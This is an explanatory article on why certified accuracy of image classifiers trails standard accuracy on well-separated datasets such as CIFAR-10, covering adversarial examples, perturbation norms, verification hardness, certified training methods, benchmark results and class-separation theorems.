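# Why certified accuracy lags behind standard accuracy on well-separated datasets

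## What do standard accuracy and certified accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The usual measure of its quality is standard accuracy (also called clean or natural accuracy), the share of test images it labels correctly. A network with high standard accuracy can still change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A certified defence provides a mathematical proof for individual images that no change below a stated size can alter the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the defence provides that proof.

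Certified accuracy is far below standard accuracy on the common research benchmarks. This is odd because these datasets are well separated, meaning that images of different classes are much further apart than the size of the permitted alterations. At least for the images collected so far, a classifier could in theory label every image correctly and never change its answer within the permitted distance.

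### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an imperceptible but carefully chosen perturbation of a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture or different training data.

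In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value one small step in that direction. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The step was the smallest that an 8-bit image file can record, or 1/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

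Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so small a step matters using a weighted sum, the basic operation in a neural network. Suppose the sum has n inputs and its weights have average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with weights of average size 0.01 and a step of 8/255, the sum shifts by almost 1, although each input contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why a network can tolerate noisy images and still fail on images altered in this way.

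All of this assumes that the perturbed image of the panda still shows a panda. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) explicitly assumes that the label people gave the original image remains correct, because the perturbation is too small to change the true class. Whether this holds depends on how large a perturbation is allowed.

### Norms and radii

A perturbation of a 32 by 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 changes, one per pixel value. Its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, and its l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity ball of radius ε around an image contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, and the l2 ball contains every image within Euclidean distance ε of the original.

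Most of the evidence concerns CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. Its usual l-infinity radii are 2/255 and 8/255. For TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger pictures, 1/255 is common. Researchers using the l2 norm usually report results at a radius of 36/255 or 1.

The shared denominator makes 36/255 look like a bigger allowance than 8/255. On a 32 by 32 colour image the arithmetic comes out like this:

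| Radius | Largest change to one pixel value | Largest l2 length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 1/255 | 0.22 |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| l2, 36/255 | 36/255 | 0.14 |
| l2, 1 | 255/255 | 1.00 |

The 1.74 is the l2 length of a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, calculated as the square root of 3,072 (about 55.4) times 8/255. That is about twelve times the l2 radius of 36/255. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 36/255 would move each value by only two-thirds of an 8-bit step. But the l2 ball also contains images in which a single value has moved by 36 steps, and the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 excludes those. Neither ball contains the other, so if one method has a higher certified accuracy at l2 radius 36/255 than another has at l-infinity radius 8/255, that is not evidence that the first method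 is better.

### Four accuracies and their order

For a given norm and radius ε, a network is robust at an image if it gives the same label to every input within distance ε of that image. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images at which it is both correct and robust. At radius zero, this equals standard accuracy, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. At any useful radius, robust accuracy usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so researchers report two substitutes.

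To measure empirical robust accuracy, the experimenter runs a set of attacks, which are search procedures for adversarial examples, and counts the images on which they find no error. Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both correct and proven robust. Correctness has to be checked separately because a proof of robustness shows only that the label is stable, and a wrong label can be stable too.

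The four numbers always fall in the same order:

certified ≤ robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ standard

A valid proof of robustness exists only where the network is robust, so every image in the certified count is also in the robust count. If the network is correct and robust at an image, no attack can succeed there, so the image is also in the empirical count. The ball includes the unperturbed image, so the network must also label that image correctly if it survives every attack. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two inequalities to bound robust accuracy from below by certified accuracy and from above by empirical accuracy.

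The first inequality requires sound proofs, which are not guaranteed in practice. Verifiers, the programs that produce the proofs, have bugs, and many of them reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of this annual contest tightened their rules to address this. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. In the 2026 results, 94 answers from one entrant, NeuralSAT, were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, while the winner had one such answer.

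A toy test set of ten images shows how the numbers come apart.

| Images | Situation | Standard | Empirical robust | Robust | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Robust, with a proof | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | Robust, without a proof | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | Adversarial example exists, attacks miss it | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8–9 | Attacks find an adversarial example | yes | no | no | no |
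| 10 | Wrong label on the unperturbed image | no | no | no | no |
| Share | | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

An experimenter would know the 90%, 70% and 40% figures but not the 60%. Every attack and every attempted proof fails on images 5, 6 and 7, so the experimenter can't tell them apart.

The distance from 90% to 40% thus mixes two different failures. On images 7, 8 and 9 the prediction is not robust, and no verifier, however good, could certify it; the network itself has to change. On images 5 and 6 the network is already fine and only the proof is missing. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool and offer no practical way of proving it, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify and may have such small margins that the certificates are worthless. (The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the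 highest score of any other class.)

### Why proofs are hard to get

To certify an image, a verifier has to prove that the margin of the correct class stays positive throughout the ball. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin, and the image is certified if that bound is positive. If the true minimum is 0.3 but the bound is −0.5, the verifier returns "unknown", and the image falls in the same category as images 5 and 6 in the table. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample. Complete verifiers usually use branch and bound, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* as incomplete bounding inside a search. The verifier splits the problem into cases, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose.

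With a time limit, even a complete verifier can leave some images undecided. For one benchmark in the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen took six networks whose training was meant to make proofs easy and ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest, for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Depending on the network, between 1.32% and 14.33% of the images timed out. The highest timeout rate was for a CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, which had 85.37% standard accuracy and 60.28% certified accuracy.

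The difficulty comes from the network's ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are active (passing their input through) and which are inactive, the network is a linear function, and checking it over a box is a linear program that computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n patterns of active and inactive units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which is tiny by the standards of image recognition but already allows up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

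Katz and colleagues argued that no method can efficiently avoid the enumeration in every case, unless a long list of famously hard problems can also be solved efficiently. Their argument encodes 3-SAT in a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". If true is 1 and false is 0, then 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which takes a single ReLU, equals 1 exactly when at least one of a, b and c is true. The sum of these clause outputs equals the number of clauses only when the assignment satisfies all of them.

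A network accepts any number between 0 and 1, so the construction needs a check that forces each input to be 0 or 1. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that the original check also allowed intermediate values. They replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and negative in between.

With that repair, 3-SAT can be reduced to image robustness. The score of class B is the clause total plus all the checks, and the score of class A is a constant equal to the number of clauses. At the centre of the box, where every input is ½, class A has the higher score. Class B can tie with it only if every check is 0 and every clause holds. So label A is robust in the l-infinity ball of radius ½ around a uniform grey input (counting a tie as a change) exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution. This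 makes exact verification of ReLU networks NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the general verification problem stays hard even for networks with a single layer and one output, though it becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The extended version of their work, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves hardness for networks that use only ReLU activations. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that brute-force enumeration is close to optimal in how its running time grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands of inputs.

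These are worst-case results, and a network trained on photographs need not resemble one that encodes a logic puzzle. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* suggests getting around the hardness with special architectures or with training that guarantees efficient verification, and certified defences use both.

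### Training for robustness, and training for proof

The simplest way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it the right labels for the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result is empirical. It covers only their own one-step attack, and a stronger attack could have caused more errors. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later gave the method its standard form, which minimises the highest loss (the training penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) anywhere in the ball. They approximated that maximum with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps to increase the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

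Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because an attack may miss the worst point, and it doesn't prove that the finished network is robust. Certified training usually minimises an upper bound computed by an incomplete verifier, so lowering the bound also forces down the true worst-case loss. Kaulen and colleagues note that the resulting networks are easier to verify but generally do far worse on unperturbed images than conventionally trained ones.

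Certified defences come in three main families. Bound propagation, the main approach for l-infinity balls, computes bounds on every neuron's possible values, layer by layer, and certifies an image if those bounds guarantee that the correct class gets the highest score. Its best-known training method, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses the crudest bounds, a lower and an upper limit for each neuron.

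Lipschitz-bounded networks, which mostly target l2 balls, have layers that limit how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. The margin on the unperturbed image then gives a certified radius, so certifying an image requires running the network only once.

Randomized smoothing, also mainly an l2 method, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and takes the majority vote as the prediction. A more lopsided vote gives a larger certified radius, but the guarantee holds only with a stated statistical confidence. Each prediction also requires many runs of the network.

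## How large is the gap, and at which step is accuracy lost?

The gap depends mostly on the dataset and the radius. On MNIST, the best networks now certify 94% of test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, within five points of their standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, about a tenth as large, the best certified accuracy in recent comparisons is around 40%, and the network that reaches it has a standard accuracy of only 55%.

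### The best scores in recent comparisons

For l-infinity perturbations, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares earlier methods with a new one, AD-CERT, which trains a network on interval bounds while making it imitate an adversarially trained one. The earlier methods include MTL-IBP, which adds an adversarial loss to an interval-bound loss, and SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network without ReLUs. Kaulen and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP and got a higher certified accuracy on TinyImageNet than AD-CERT's. For l2 perturbations, the highest scores come from the Lipschitz-bounded networks in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which have up to two billion parameters.

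| Dataset | Radius | Method | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 28.19 |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | 30.67 |
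| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0 | 22.4 |

SortNet leads only at 8/255. At 2/255 it certifies 56.94% of CIFAR-10 images, eight points fewer than AD-CERT, and on TinyImageNet it certifies 18.18%.

Certified accuracy under l2 perturbations falls quickly as the radius grows. The LipNeXt network with 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 has 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255, and even the largest of these radii is only about 0.42. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. The network trained for radius 1 has a standard accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for 36/255, so much of the accuracy lost at the larger radius is already lost on unperturbed images.

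Every certificate in the table is deterministic, so scores from randomized smoothing, whose guarantees are statistical, are not directly comparable with these.

The difference between standard and certified accuracy is a poor measure of the gap, because a method can shrink it by getting worse at ordinary classification. Kaulen and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain IBP that has 69.18% standard and 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255. The difference is 13.2 points, compared with 14.1 for AD-CERT, but AD-CERT is about ten points better on both measures. The same thing happens with l2 perturbations. AOL, an older Lipschitz-bounded design in Hu and colleagues' comparison, has 71.6% standard and 64.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, a difference of under eight points. LipNeXt has a difference of almost twelve points but is more accurate on both measures. Finding where accuracy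 is lost therefore requires a reference point outside the certified network.

### From teacher to certified student

AD-CERT provides one because it uses two networks with the same architecture, CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network used in most work on certified training. The teacher is an ordinary adversarially trained network. The student is trained on perturbed images to reproduce the teacher's scores for the unperturbed versions, and a second term in its loss penalises loose interval bounds.

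Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on every image that the student labelled correctly. They then tried to prove robustness for the images on which every attack failed, starting with verifiers that need little compute and ending with the branch-and-bound search of α,β-CROWN, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. This gives four numbers for each benchmark.

| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MNIST, 0.3 |
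| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, unperturbed images | 88.67 | 73.55 | 46.78 | 99.43 |
| Student, unperturbed images | 79.21 | 53.69 | 40.06 | 98.85 |
| Student, under attack | 68.39 | 36.69 | 31.14 | 94.64 |
| Student, certified | 65.08 | 35.84 | 28.19 | 93.98 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's accuracy on unperturbed images is 19.86 points below the teacher's. Attacks lower the student's accuracy by another 17.00 points, to 36.69%. The verifier fails to prove robustness for a further 0.85% of the test images, which leaves certified accuracy at 35.84%. The student's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited time could certify at most 85 more of the 10,000 test images, so the verifier is not what keeps this network's certified accuracy low.

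At 2/255, accuracy falls by 9.46 points from teacher to student, another 10.82 under attack and only 3.31 more because of missing proofs. Proofs are harder to find than at 8/255, probably because the interval bounds had much less influence on training. Melis and colleagues gave them a weight of 0.01 in the training loss, compared with 0.5 at 8/255. Verifying the student took about three days at 2/255 and ten hours at 8/255.

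More computing time would probably not recover much of the lost accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the ranking of the best networks for each method stayed the same, although total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

Unlike the student, the teacher loses its accuracy at the verification step. At 2/255, it correctly classifies 72.41% of test images under AutoAttack, four points more than the student. At 8/255, the figure is 41.99%, five points more. But when Melis and colleagues tried to verify the first ten images for each teacher, they got no proofs within 1,000 seconds per image, and they estimated the teachers' certified accuracy at approximately zero.

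Ten images is a small sample. If they were drawn at random, ten failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a certified accuracy of up to 26%. At 8/255, only about 40% of images are still classified correctly under attack, so perhaps only about four of the ten could have been verified. Adversarially trained networks have a reputation for being hard to verify, so a certified accuracy near zero is plausible, but the experiment shows only that most of the 72.41% accuracy at 2/255 is uncertified, and the evidence at 8/255 is weaker.

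Not every certified method loses as little accuracy to missing proofs as AD-CERT's student does. Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST, a method by Alessandro De Palma in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its output scores. At 2/255, their CC-DIST network classified 69.97% of images correctly under attack, more than AD-CERT's student, but they could certify only 59.80%. Missing proofs therefore lowered certified accuracy by about ten points, and by nine on TinyImageNet.

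### What the accounting leaves open

The order of the steps affects which of them looks expensive. The table goes from teacher to student first and applies the attack afterwards. One could just as well attack the teacher first and then move to the student:

| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, unperturbed images | 88.67 | 73.55 |
| Teacher, under attack | 72.41 | 41.99 |
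| Student, under attack | 68.39 | 36.69 |
| Student, certified | 65.08 | 35.84 |

The endpoints are the same, but attacks on the teacher now account for 31.56 of the 37.71 points lost at 8/255 and 16.26 of the 23.59 points lost at 2/255. Switching to a certifiable network accounts for only 5.30 and 4.02 points, respectively. In this breakdown, most of the loss occurs before certification, so an explanation of the gap has to cover adversarially trained networks too.

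Both orders are legitimate, and we can reconcile them by looking at which correct classifications the student loses. Melis and colleagues also trained a student without the interval-bound term, using a teacher that scored 78.95% on unperturbed images. That student scored 77.08% on unperturbed images and 41.64% under attack, so imitation alone does little harm. With the interval-bound term and the same teacher, the figures were 53.49% and 36.46%. The term therefore lowered standard accuracy by about 24 points but accuracy under attack by only about 5. On net, about 18 of the 24 points came from images that the student trained without the term classified correctly only when they were not attacked, and those images could not have counted towards certified accuracy.

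This doesn't explain why the interval-bound term lowers accuracy so much. The bounds might be so loose that training penalizes networks that are in fact robust, or a network with tight interval bounds might be unable to represent a good classifier. Test scores can't show which explanation is right, or why attacks cause some images to be misclassified. The classes might overlap at this radius, there might be too few training images, or the CNN7 might be too small. Each of these would produce the same 41.99%.

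The standard accuracy from which the gap is measured is also somewhat arbitrary. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues tried four teachers with standard accuracies between 73.55% and 78.95%. The students' certified accuracy varied only from 35.21% to 35.84%, but the drop in standard accuracy from teacher to student ranged from 20 to more than 25 points. The teacher in the table had the lowest standard accuracy and produced the best student. A CNN7 can exceed even 78.95% on CIFAR-10 if it doesn't need to be robust at 8/255. One student that only imitated the 2/255 teacher on unperturbed images reached 89.89%, which is 54 points above 35.84%, the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 among the four students.

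Adversarial training can produce more robust networks than these teachers. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the highest robust accuracy measured by attack on CIFAR-10, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. Certified methods have not improved as much at the larger l-infinity radius, so the gap of about five points between teacher and student probably understates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof when the best available training is used for both.

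### How far to trust the scores

Differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean very little. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy around 36%, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about half a point (less when two methods are compared on the same images). Training adds more randomness. Melis and colleagues trained three methods at 8/255 with three random seeds each. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% ± 0.15 certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% ± 0.90. AD-CERT looks better and steadier, but its lead of 0.73 points is smaller than MTL-IBP's spread, and three seeds are too few to estimate either figure precisely.

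Results also change when somebody else runs the method. De Palma's published score for CC-DIST at 2/255 is 64.60%, almost level with AD-CERT, while the rerun by Melis and colleagues gave the 59.80% mentioned above. Melis and colleagues used a different teacher and acknowledge that more tuning might close the gap. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that details of the set-up can change certified accuracy by nearly five percentage points, more than the difference between most of the leading methods.

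A more systematic problem is that researchers commonly choose their training settings based on test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to keep their scores comparable with earlier ones, then measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by repeating the search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The networks tuned on the test set did better in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published scores substantially overstate how well these networks do on new images. Some of the difference could also come from training on fewer images, if the held-out fifth never went back into training. The retuned MTL-IBP score on TinyImageNet has the same bias, so part of its lead over AD-CERT may not be real.

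Certificates for Lipschitz-bounded networks may also be invalid. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the reference code for GloRo, an earlier method of this kind, that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed for. The power method, a common way to estimate how far a layer can stretch distances, is a general risk. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a certified radius. LipNeXt does not depend on that estimate, but it trains in reduced precision, and Brau and colleagues point out that its guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. They do not report a false certificate from LipNeXt.

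### Trade-offs, and the stall at 8/255

Certified training methods have settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so each method can produce a range of networks, but most papers report only one. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network from the same method beats on both measures. To find the fronts, they ran an automated search of 300 training runs per method and benchmark. They guided the search with incomplete verification, which takes little compute, and scored the best networks at the end with α,β-CROWN.

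In three results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, higher standard accuracy comes with lower certified accuracy. AD-CERT has 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy. SABR, which computes interval bounds over a small box around an adversarial example, reaches 81.96% and 64.11% after retuning. A network from the 2026 verification contest has 85.37% and 60.28%. Compared with AD-CERT, the contest network's standard accuracy is about six points higher and its certified accuracy about five points lower.

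The search also showed that some of the older results were poorly tuned. The next table compares one retuned network per method with the scores from CTBench, a 2025 library and benchmark by Yuhao Mao and colleagues, who had already tuned each method by grid search. Each cell gives standard and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP is a 2020 method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones.

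| Method | 2/255, CTBench | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, CTBench | 8/255, retuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

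At a perturbation radius of 2/255, newer methods are clearly better than plain IBP even when all methods get the same tuning budget. The difference is larger on TinyImageNet, where retuned IBP certifies 21.60% of images and retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67%.

At 8/255 the advantage has almost disappeared. The four retuned networks are within about one percentage point of each other in certified accuracy, with plain IBP the highest, and all four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST at radius 0.3, where retuned IBP reaches 94.00% certified accuracy, level with AD-CERT. They suspect that interval-based training has reached a limit there.

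Certified accuracy has also improved much less at 8/255 than at 2/255. At 8/255, a 2021 version of IBP training by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues reached 34.97%, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% five years later, a gain of 0.87 points. Over the same period, the gain at 2/255 was more than twelve points, from 52.85% to 65.08%. The only clearly higher score at 8/255 in these comparisons is SortNet's 40.39%, from 2022, so the barrier, if there is one, seems to be specific to interval-based training of ReLU networks rather than common to all certification.

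## How far apart are the classes in the benchmark datasets, and what does that guarantee?

Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54/255 in at least one pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can't turn one into the other, or even get halfway. This rules out the simplest explanation of the gap, that differently labelled images are too close together for any classifier to be robust on both. It also implies that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these images, but the classifier in the proof needs to know their labels in advance.

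### Distances in l-infinity

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training and test image, they used an exact search to find the nearest training image with a different label. They covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes built from part of ImageNet).

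The perturbation radius has to stay below half the separation distance, not just below the full distance. Suppose two images of different classes are 0.05 apart and the radius is 0.03. The point midway between them is within the radius of both, so whatever label the classifier gives there is wrong for one of them.

| Dataset | Train-train minimum | Test-train minimum | Half the smaller one | Usual radius |
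| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 (94/255) | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) | 2/255 or 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.005 (about 1/255) |

All four datasets pass, though SVHN has much less room than CIFAR-10. MNIST at radius 0.3 has the least room, since 0.369 is only 1.2 times the radius, but the best networks certify 94% of its test images. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the ratio is more than 13, and the best l-infinity network in the comparisons above certifies 65%. So the minimum distance between classes is a poor guide to the size of the gap between certified and standard accuracy.

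Yang and colleagues had to clean two of the datasets first. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as "one" and once as "five", which makes the separation distance zero. The next-closest pair contains a clear labelling mistake. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raises the minimum to the 0.094 in the table. Restricted ImageNet has three images that appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images.

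Removing them seems fair to me, because a classifier that gets three SVHN images wrong can still be robustly correct on 99.996% of the training set. But the need to remove them shows that the minimum distance between classes is a fragile summary. A single wrong label can bring it to zero while barely changing how well a classifier could do.

Yang and colleagues didn't report distances between pairs of test images, which strictly determine whether perfect robust accuracy on the test set is possible. This probably doesn't matter, because CIFAR-10 has about ten times as many test-train pairs as test-test pairs, so a test-test pair much closer than the closest test-train pair would be surprising.

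### Distances in l2

The l-infinity results don't show whether the classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for the usual l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141. Two images are always at least as far apart in l2 as in l-infinity, so the l2 separation distance of CIFAR-10 is at least 0.212. Half of that is 0.106, which is less than the radius.

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated the lowest error any classifier could have under l2 attack on 2,000 training images from each of two classes. They did this for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 needed a much larger attack radius than the other two before the best possible classifier could only guess. They put their l-infinity results in an appendix because the classes were so well separated that the bounds were less interesting.

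Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to all ten classes and the full training sets. They connect two images of different classes whenever the balls around them overlap. No classifier can be robustly correct on both images in a connected pair, so it must fail on at least one of them. A classifier that answers at random can split this loss between the two images, so the smallest possible total loss can be found with a linear program. This loss is a better summary than the minimum distance because a single mislabelled image adds at most one error to it, but can determine the minimum distance by itself.

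Calculating the optimal loss exactly takes too much computation for ten classes, so Dai and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on it. The two bounds are nearly equal at the radii researchers normally use. For CIFAR-10, they give an optimal loss of 0 at radii 1 and 2. The best certified networks on a public leaderboard at the time had losses of 0.6 and 0.8 at those radii, which correspond to certified accuracies of 40% and 20%.

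Reading this as the size of the avoidable loss has two problems. The optimum is for training images, whereas leaderboards score networks on test images, so part of the difference could come from a failure to generalise. The zeros also appear to be rounded, since Dai and colleagues also give 0 for MNIST at radius 2 but 0.0045 for just the digits 1, 4 and 7. Neither problem changes the main finding that overlap among the collected images explains almost none of the loss.

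The average l2 distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. For MNIST it is between 4.3 and 7.1. Dai and colleagues don't state the minimum, but their other results give a rough range for CIFAR-10. A loss of 0 at radius 2 means that almost no differently labelled images are within 4 of each other. At radius 3 they count about three million triples of images from three different classes whose balls share a common point, so some pairs must be at most 6 apart. A radius of 36/255 requires a distance of only 0.28, and a radius of 1 requires 2, so the CIFAR-10 classes are also more than far enough apart in l2.

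### Why separation makes a perfect classifier possible

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy exists whenever the supports of different classes are at least 2r apart. The support of a class is the set of all its possible images, so the assumption covers images outside the dataset as well as those in it.

The classifier gives each class i a score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point in the support of class i) / r

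and chooses the class with the lowest score. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. Move an input by a distance t. By the triangle inequality, the point of class i that used to be nearest is now at most t further away, so the distance to the class grows by at most t. The same argument in reverse shows that it shrinks by at most t. Each score therefore changes by at most t/r, which makes it 1/r-Lipschitz.
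2. Take a real image of class y. It belongs to the support of y, so its score for y is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away and has a score of at least 2.
3. Perturb this image by some t smaller than r. The score for y is now at most t/r, which is below 1, and every other score is at least 2 − t/r, which is above 1. The classifier still chooses y.

For a perturbation of exactly r, the last step allows a tie. Yang and colleagues include this radius in their theorem, but if two points from different classes are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can label their midpoint correctly for both. The theorem holds for every radius below r, and for r itself if the separation is strictly greater than 2r.

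The same three steps also provide a certificate. Anyone who could compute the distances to the supports could verify from the scores on the unperturbed image that the label can't change. So the theorem implies perfect certified accuracy as well as perfect robust accuracy.

For example, class A might consist of the points 0 and 11 on a line, and class B of the points 4 and 5. The closest pair from different classes is 0 and 4, so the separation distance is 4 and r is 2.

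| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Scores for A and B | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 and 2 | A |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.95 and 1.05 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | tie |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 and 0 | B |
| 6.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.05 and 0.95 | B |
| 9.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0.95 and 2.05 | A |
| 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 and 3 | A |

The label changes at 2 and at 8. All four points keep their label under any shift smaller than 2, although no single threshold could separate A from B.

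### What happens with a sample

In practice nobody knows the supports. The obvious substitute is to measure distances to the training images, which gives the nearest-neighbour classifier. Yang and colleagues point out that this classifier matches the one in their proof only when the supports are known or the sample is infinitely large.

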